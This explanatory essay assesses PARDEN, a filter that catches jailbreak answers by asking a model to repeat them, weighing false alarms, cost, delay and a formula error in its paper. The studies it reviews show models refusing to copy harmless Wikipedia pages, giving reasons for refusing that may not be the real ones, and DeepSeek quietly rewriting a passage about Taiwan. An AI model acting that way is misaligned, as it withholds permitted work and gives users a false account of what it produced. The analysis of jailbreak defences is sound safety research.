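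On 100,000 queries, Anthropic's newer filter would raise at most 50 false alarms, compared with about 2,000 for PARDEN, but the data differ too much for a fair comparison. The Anthropic filter looks for one group of weapons, which few users bring up, while PARDEN reacts to anything the model has learned to refuse. PARDEN's 2 percent false-alarm rate also comes from a small research collection and an old 7-billion-parameter model, with the threshold set to catch 90 percent of a particular set of harmful answers. The live test of Anthropic's filter has no matching true positive rate. The comparison does show the standard a filter has to meet before a large service will run it on everything. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that even a false-alarm rate of 0.38 percent, together with the extra computation, had limited the use of the earlier system.

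Operators accept more false alarms when a miss could do great harm. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model, with deliberately broad filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train rival models on its output. Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions. This rate is lower than it seems next to PARDEN's, because a session can contain many answers. If PARDEN had a 2 percent chance of wrongly flagging each harmless answer, independently of the others, about a third of sessions with 20 harmless answers would have at least one false alarm.

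A false alarm on Fable 5 also inconveniences the user less than a refusal would, because a less capable Claude model answers instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch so that it could release the model while refining the filter. By August, a retrained filter sent about 85 percent fewer biology queries to the weaker model in the company's tests.

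The next version followed in September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool could expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filter. Part of that drop came from a policy change that allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said the filters were still more likely to trigger than those on its Opus 5 model. *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the version released in November, still warns that many queries about cybersecurity and biology go to weaker models, but gives no false-alarm rate.

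## When refusing to repeat is a poor sign of harm

PARDEN works only if the checking model refuses to copy harmful text but copies harmless text accurately, and only if the harm is visible in the answer itself. Each condition fails in some cases, and indirect evidence suggests that several newer models refuse to copy harmful text less reliably than Llama 2 did.

### Models that copy harmful text

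Zhang and colleagues tried PARDEN with Mistral-7B as the checker, a model with no safety training that they say produces harmful content whenever someone asks for it. To catch 90 percent of the harmful answers, PARDEN had to flag every harmless answer too in four of five tests. In the fifth, on Claude 2.1's insults and threats, it had to flag 34 percent of the harmless answers.

A false positive rate (FPR) of exactly 100 percent probably means that Mistral copied more than a tenth of the harmful answers perfectly. A perfect copy has a BLEU score of 1, so catching 90 percent of them would require a threshold above 1, which would flag every answer. Self-classification was also nearly useless with Mistral, with FPRs between 80 and almost 100 percent. The model that writes the answers doesn't need safety training, though, so an operator could run Mistral as the chatbot and have a safety-trained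 model check its answers.

Safety training may not be enough either, because a model that refuses harmful requests may still process harmful text that a user pastes in. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, measured how often this happens. They had an uncensored model write texts involving harassment, hate, self-harm, sex and violence, and kept 1,357 that OpenAI's moderation tool classed as harmful. They then asked nine models to do nine harmless tasks with each text, such as translating, polishing or summarizing it, and used the same tool to judge the replies.

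| Model | Harmful replies, average over nine tasks |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 4.3% |
| Llama 2 | 8.7% |
| Gemma | 11.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.9% |
| Vicuna | 43.2% |
| Qwen3 | 43.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.8% |

Llama 2, the checker in PARDEN's main experiment, had the second-lowest rate. The rates for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3, the newest models in the test, were four to five times as high. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worst and Llama 3 did better than Llama 2, so age alone doesn't explain the differences. Zhang and colleagues expected defences built on language models to improve as the models did, but this test shows no steady progress in the ability PARDEN needs.

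None of the nine tasks involved copying text word for word, so the evidence is indirect. The averages also include tasks such as writing new posts on the same topic, where the replies were rarely harmful. Translation is closer to copying because it preserves the whole content. Models gave harmful replies to translation requests 51 percent of the time on average, with Gemini 3 Pro at 61 percent and Qwen3 at 96 percent. If Qwen3 repeats texts of this kind as often as it translates them, PARDEN would be of little use with it on such texts.

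The subject of the text also made a large difference. On average, GPT-5.2 gave harmful replies in about seven of the nine tasks when the text was violent, but in fewer than two when it was hateful. A PARDEN test on AdvBench's insults could therefore make GPT-5.2 look like a better checker than it would be on other harmful answers. Chu and colleagues had no separate category for cybercrime or weapons, so their results provide little evidence about answers that explain how to write malware or build a bomb.

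One of their smaller experiments is more favourable to PARDEN. They told six older models, including Llama 2, to check whether a text was acceptable before translating it. On 94 hateful texts, the share of harmful replies fell below 5 percent for five of the models and from 100 to 28 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The word "safely" in PARDEN's prompt might have a similar effect, but it is a much weaker cue than an instruction to check the text first and work step by step.

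That instruction also asks the model for a judgement, which is what PARDEN was meant to avoid. The judgements worked well here. In more than 93 percent of cases, each model's decision to translate or refuse matched its own verdict on the text. This counts against domain shift as a general explanation, at least for blatantly hateful text. However, Chu and colleagues included no harmless texts, so the check may have made the models refuse more often whether or not a text was harmful. They also didn't try the check on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Qwen3.

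### Should a model refuse to copy harmful text?

Chu and colleagues regard the harmful replies as a failure of safety training. They compare the models with professional translators, whose code of ethics requires them to turn down material that could harm the public. OpenAI, by contrast, says in the October 27, 2025 version of its *Model Spec* that its models should comply with limited requests to transform text the user has supplied, even if the result would normally be disallowed. The examples include translating, paraphrasing, summarizing, classifying and encoding.

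OpenAI reasons that someone who already has a text gains little from a transformed version, which simpler tools could often produce. The model still must not add harmful details or fix errors in instructions meant to cause harm, and the exception covers only the company's rules on restricted and sensitive content. OpenAI's examples don't include word-for-word copying, but the reasoning applies to it even more strongly, because a copy adds nothing. Rando and colleagues made a similar point about requests to repeat harmful text. PARDEN puts the answer it is testing into a user's message, so a model trained on this rule would have a reason to copy it.

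The rule mentions classification, and OpenAI gives content moderation as a legitimate use. A model that followed the rule would label a harmful text when asked, and would probably copy it too. Self-classification would then match the model's training better than repetition, reversing the domain shift behind PARDEN. But OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, so the rule is better evidence of the company's aims than of how its models behave. The company has also revised the document since, and its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced additional principles for users under 18 that December.

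### Harmless text that models refuse or change

GPT-5 sometimes refuses to copy a text because of its content, even when the text comes from an encyclopedia. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) sent models "repeat after me:" followed by a Wikipedia page. They used 3,121 pages on social issues and repeated the test about every two weeks in the summer of 2025. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of the requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2 percent. The Chinese model DeepSeek refused 2.5 percent in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese translation.

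Each of these refusals would be a false alarm under PARDEN. GPT-4.1 cited length in about 70 percent of its refusals, and GPT-5 in 5 percent. Excluding refusals over length, both models refused a little over 1 percent of the time. The typical page was about 19,000 characters long, far longer than most chatbot answers, so such refusals should be rare with ordinary answers. Stopping the copy early would not prevent a refusal over a very long answer, because the model still receives the whole text and isn't told that the software will stop it.

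The other reasons included copyright, possible defamation, claims the model could not verify and graphic content. GPT-5 refused to copy a page on capital punishment in Indonesia because of its descriptions of violence. The copyright concern was misplaced, since Wikipedia's licence allows copying. PARDEN can't distinguish a refusal over copyright from a refusal over bomb-making, because both produce a low BLEU score.

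An operator could use software to read the reason a model gives for refusing, but Dai and colleagues doubt that the stated reasons are the real causes. For example, GPT-4.1 called a page on the persecution of Uyghurs too long to repeat, although it had copied longer pages more than 380 times.

A refusal rate of about 1 percent would be compatible with PARDEN's 2 percent FPR on Llama 2. PARDEN might also do better than the Wikipedia test suggests, because it asks a model to copy its own answers, which probably leave out much of what the model is reluctant to repeat. But refusal rates vary widely by subject. DeepSeek refused about 31 percent of the pages on topics that are politically sensitive in China, so someone who often asks about such topics could get far more false alarms than the average user.

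The refusals also changed over time. GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent in two weeks, with no announced policy change. Over the whole period, GPT-4.1 copied 5.6 percent of the pages on some attempts and refused them on others. Setting the temperature to 0, as PARDEN does, should reduce random variation but can't prevent the developer's changes. Because PARDEN automatically picks up a model's latest training, an operator who relied on a commercial model would also get new, unexplained refusals.

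Sometimes the models changed a text without openly refusing to repeat it, and Dai and colleagues did not count these cases in the refusal rates. DeepSeek replaced a passage about Taiwan with a statement that Taiwan was an inalienable part of China. Other replies stopped partway through and offered to continue. PARDEN tolerates a shortened copy, but it would give a replacement a low score and show it to the user instead of the original answer.

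BLEU does have one practical advantage, which is that PARDEN doesn't need a list of refusal phrases. Any reply that differs enough from the original gets a low score. Dai and colleagues identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, and they needed an almost entirely new list when they moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.

The same property makes ordinary copying errors a problem. Models copy gibberish badly, so a harmless list of random passwords or serial numbers might set off the filter. Current models probably make fewer such errors than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but an operator would need to test this on the kinds of answers their service produces.

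### Answers that look harmless

Zhang and colleagues found that many of the harmful answers PARDEN missed looked harmless when read alone. In one example, the request was for a review that would manipulate customer ratings for financial gain. The model wrote a glowing five-star review, then repeated it almost exactly when PARDEN prompted it to. Nothing in the review revealed that it was fake. Self-classification has the same weakness if it checks only the answer.

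Zhang and colleagues question whether this should count as a miss. The user could have gotten the same text by claiming to want a genuine review, so a filter that detected the stated purpose would be easy to evade. This is a reasonable reply for fake reviews, where the user is trying to get around the rules and can lie about the purpose.

PARDEN works less well when the user isn't trying to evade anything. One example in the *Model Spec* is a person who has lost their job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope. OpenAI wants the model to respond with support and treats a plain list of shops as a violation. The list would be harmless in almost any other conversation, and nothing in it would lead PARDEN to flag it. PARDEN was built to detect jailbreaks, and this isn't one, but an operator would still need another safeguard for it.

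Zhang and colleagues suggest two ways to include the request. The model could repeat both the prompt and the answer, although this would expose the checker to the attacker's text again. Or the operator could add a separate filter for prompts. To estimate the effect of a second filter, they let p be the share of successful jailbreaks whose answers look harmless, and assume that each filter has a true positive rate (TPR) of a and an FPR of b. With PARDEN alone,

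TPR = (1 − p)a

FPR = b

With both filters, the paper gives

TPR = (1 − p)(2a − a²) + p(1 − a)

FPR = 2b − b²

If two independent filters each catch a jailbreak with probability a, at least one of them catches it with probability 1 − (1 − a)² = 2a − a², because both miss it with probability (1 − a)². The formula for the FPR works the same way.

The last term of the TPR, p(1 − a), appears to be a mistake. When an answer looks harmless, only the prompt filter can be expected to catch the jailbreak. It does so with probability a, so the term should be pa. Under the printed formula, a perfect prompt filter (a = 1) would catch none of these jailbreaks.

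The researchers found 4 such cases among 520 examples, so p is about 0.8 percent. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.02, close to PARDEN's results on Llama 2, PARDEN alone has a TPR of 89.3 percent. Adding the prompt filter raises the TPR to 98.9 percent with the corrected term, or 98.3 percent with the printed one. It also raises the FPR from 2 to 3.96 percent.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a prompt filter would hurt performance on their data because it would raise the FPR a lot for "only small gains in TPR". But their formula gives a TPR gain of nearly ten percentage points, of which only 0.7 points come from answers that look harmless. The rest comes from a second chance to catch ordinary jailbreaks.

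That second chance depends on the two filters making independent errors. If the prompt filter missed exactly the same ordinary jailbreaks as PARDEN, the TPR would rise only to 90 percent. If both filters raised the same false alarms, the FPR would stay at 2 percent. The researchers' conclusion could still be right if the filters shared their misses but not their false alarms. This might happen if both used the same model, which could fail to recognize the same harmful subjects in prompts and answers but make unrelated copying errors in each. The paper does not report how much the errors overlap.

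Even if its errors were independent of PARDEN's, a prompt filter might not be worth adding where attacks are rare. In a service with 100 harmful answers out of 100,000, it would catch about ten more of them and add almost 2,000 false alarms. It would help more if more jailbreaks produced innocent-looking answers. If a fifth of successful jailbreaks did, PARDEN alone would catch 72 percent of all successful jailbreaks, and the two filters together would catch 97 percent. These figures assume that the prompt filter is as accurate as PARDEN, which is optimistic because the attacker writes the prompts it checks.

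### The cost of a second call

PARDEN is easy to set up because it needs no extra training and no access to a model's internal workings, but it must call the model a second time for every answer.

Dai and colleagues paid about $55 to have GPT-4.1 copy all the Wikipedia pages in full once, and between $150 and $210 with GPT-5. That is roughly 2 cents a page for GPT-4.1 and 5 to 7 cents for GPT-5, at discounted rates for requests that don't need an immediate answer. A typical chatbot answer is much shorter, and PARDEN can stop after 60 tokens without losing accuracy, so each check should cost far less than copying a Wikipedia page.

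Stopping the copy early saves less when the model writes hidden reasoning first, because a limit on the copy's length doesn't limit the reasoning. An operator could use a checker that doesn't write hidden reasoning, but would have to test whether it refuses to repeat the same answers.

Users would probably notice the delay more than the operator would notice the cost. Chatbots usually display an answer as they write it, but PARDEN can't approve an answer until it is complete. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second and produces a 600-token answer. Without PARDEN, the user starts reading almost immediately. With it, the user waits 12 seconds for the answer, a little over a second for a 60-token copy, and however long the model takes to read the repeat request. A full copy would take 12 seconds. Shortening the copy therefore removes most of the checking time, but the user still has to wait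 for the original answer to finish.

The delay wouldn't matter if a developer used PARDEN to prepare training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest running it on known jailbreaks and pairing each attack prompt with the refusal PARDEN produces. The developer could then fine-tune the model on these pairs so that it refuses similar attacks in its first answer.
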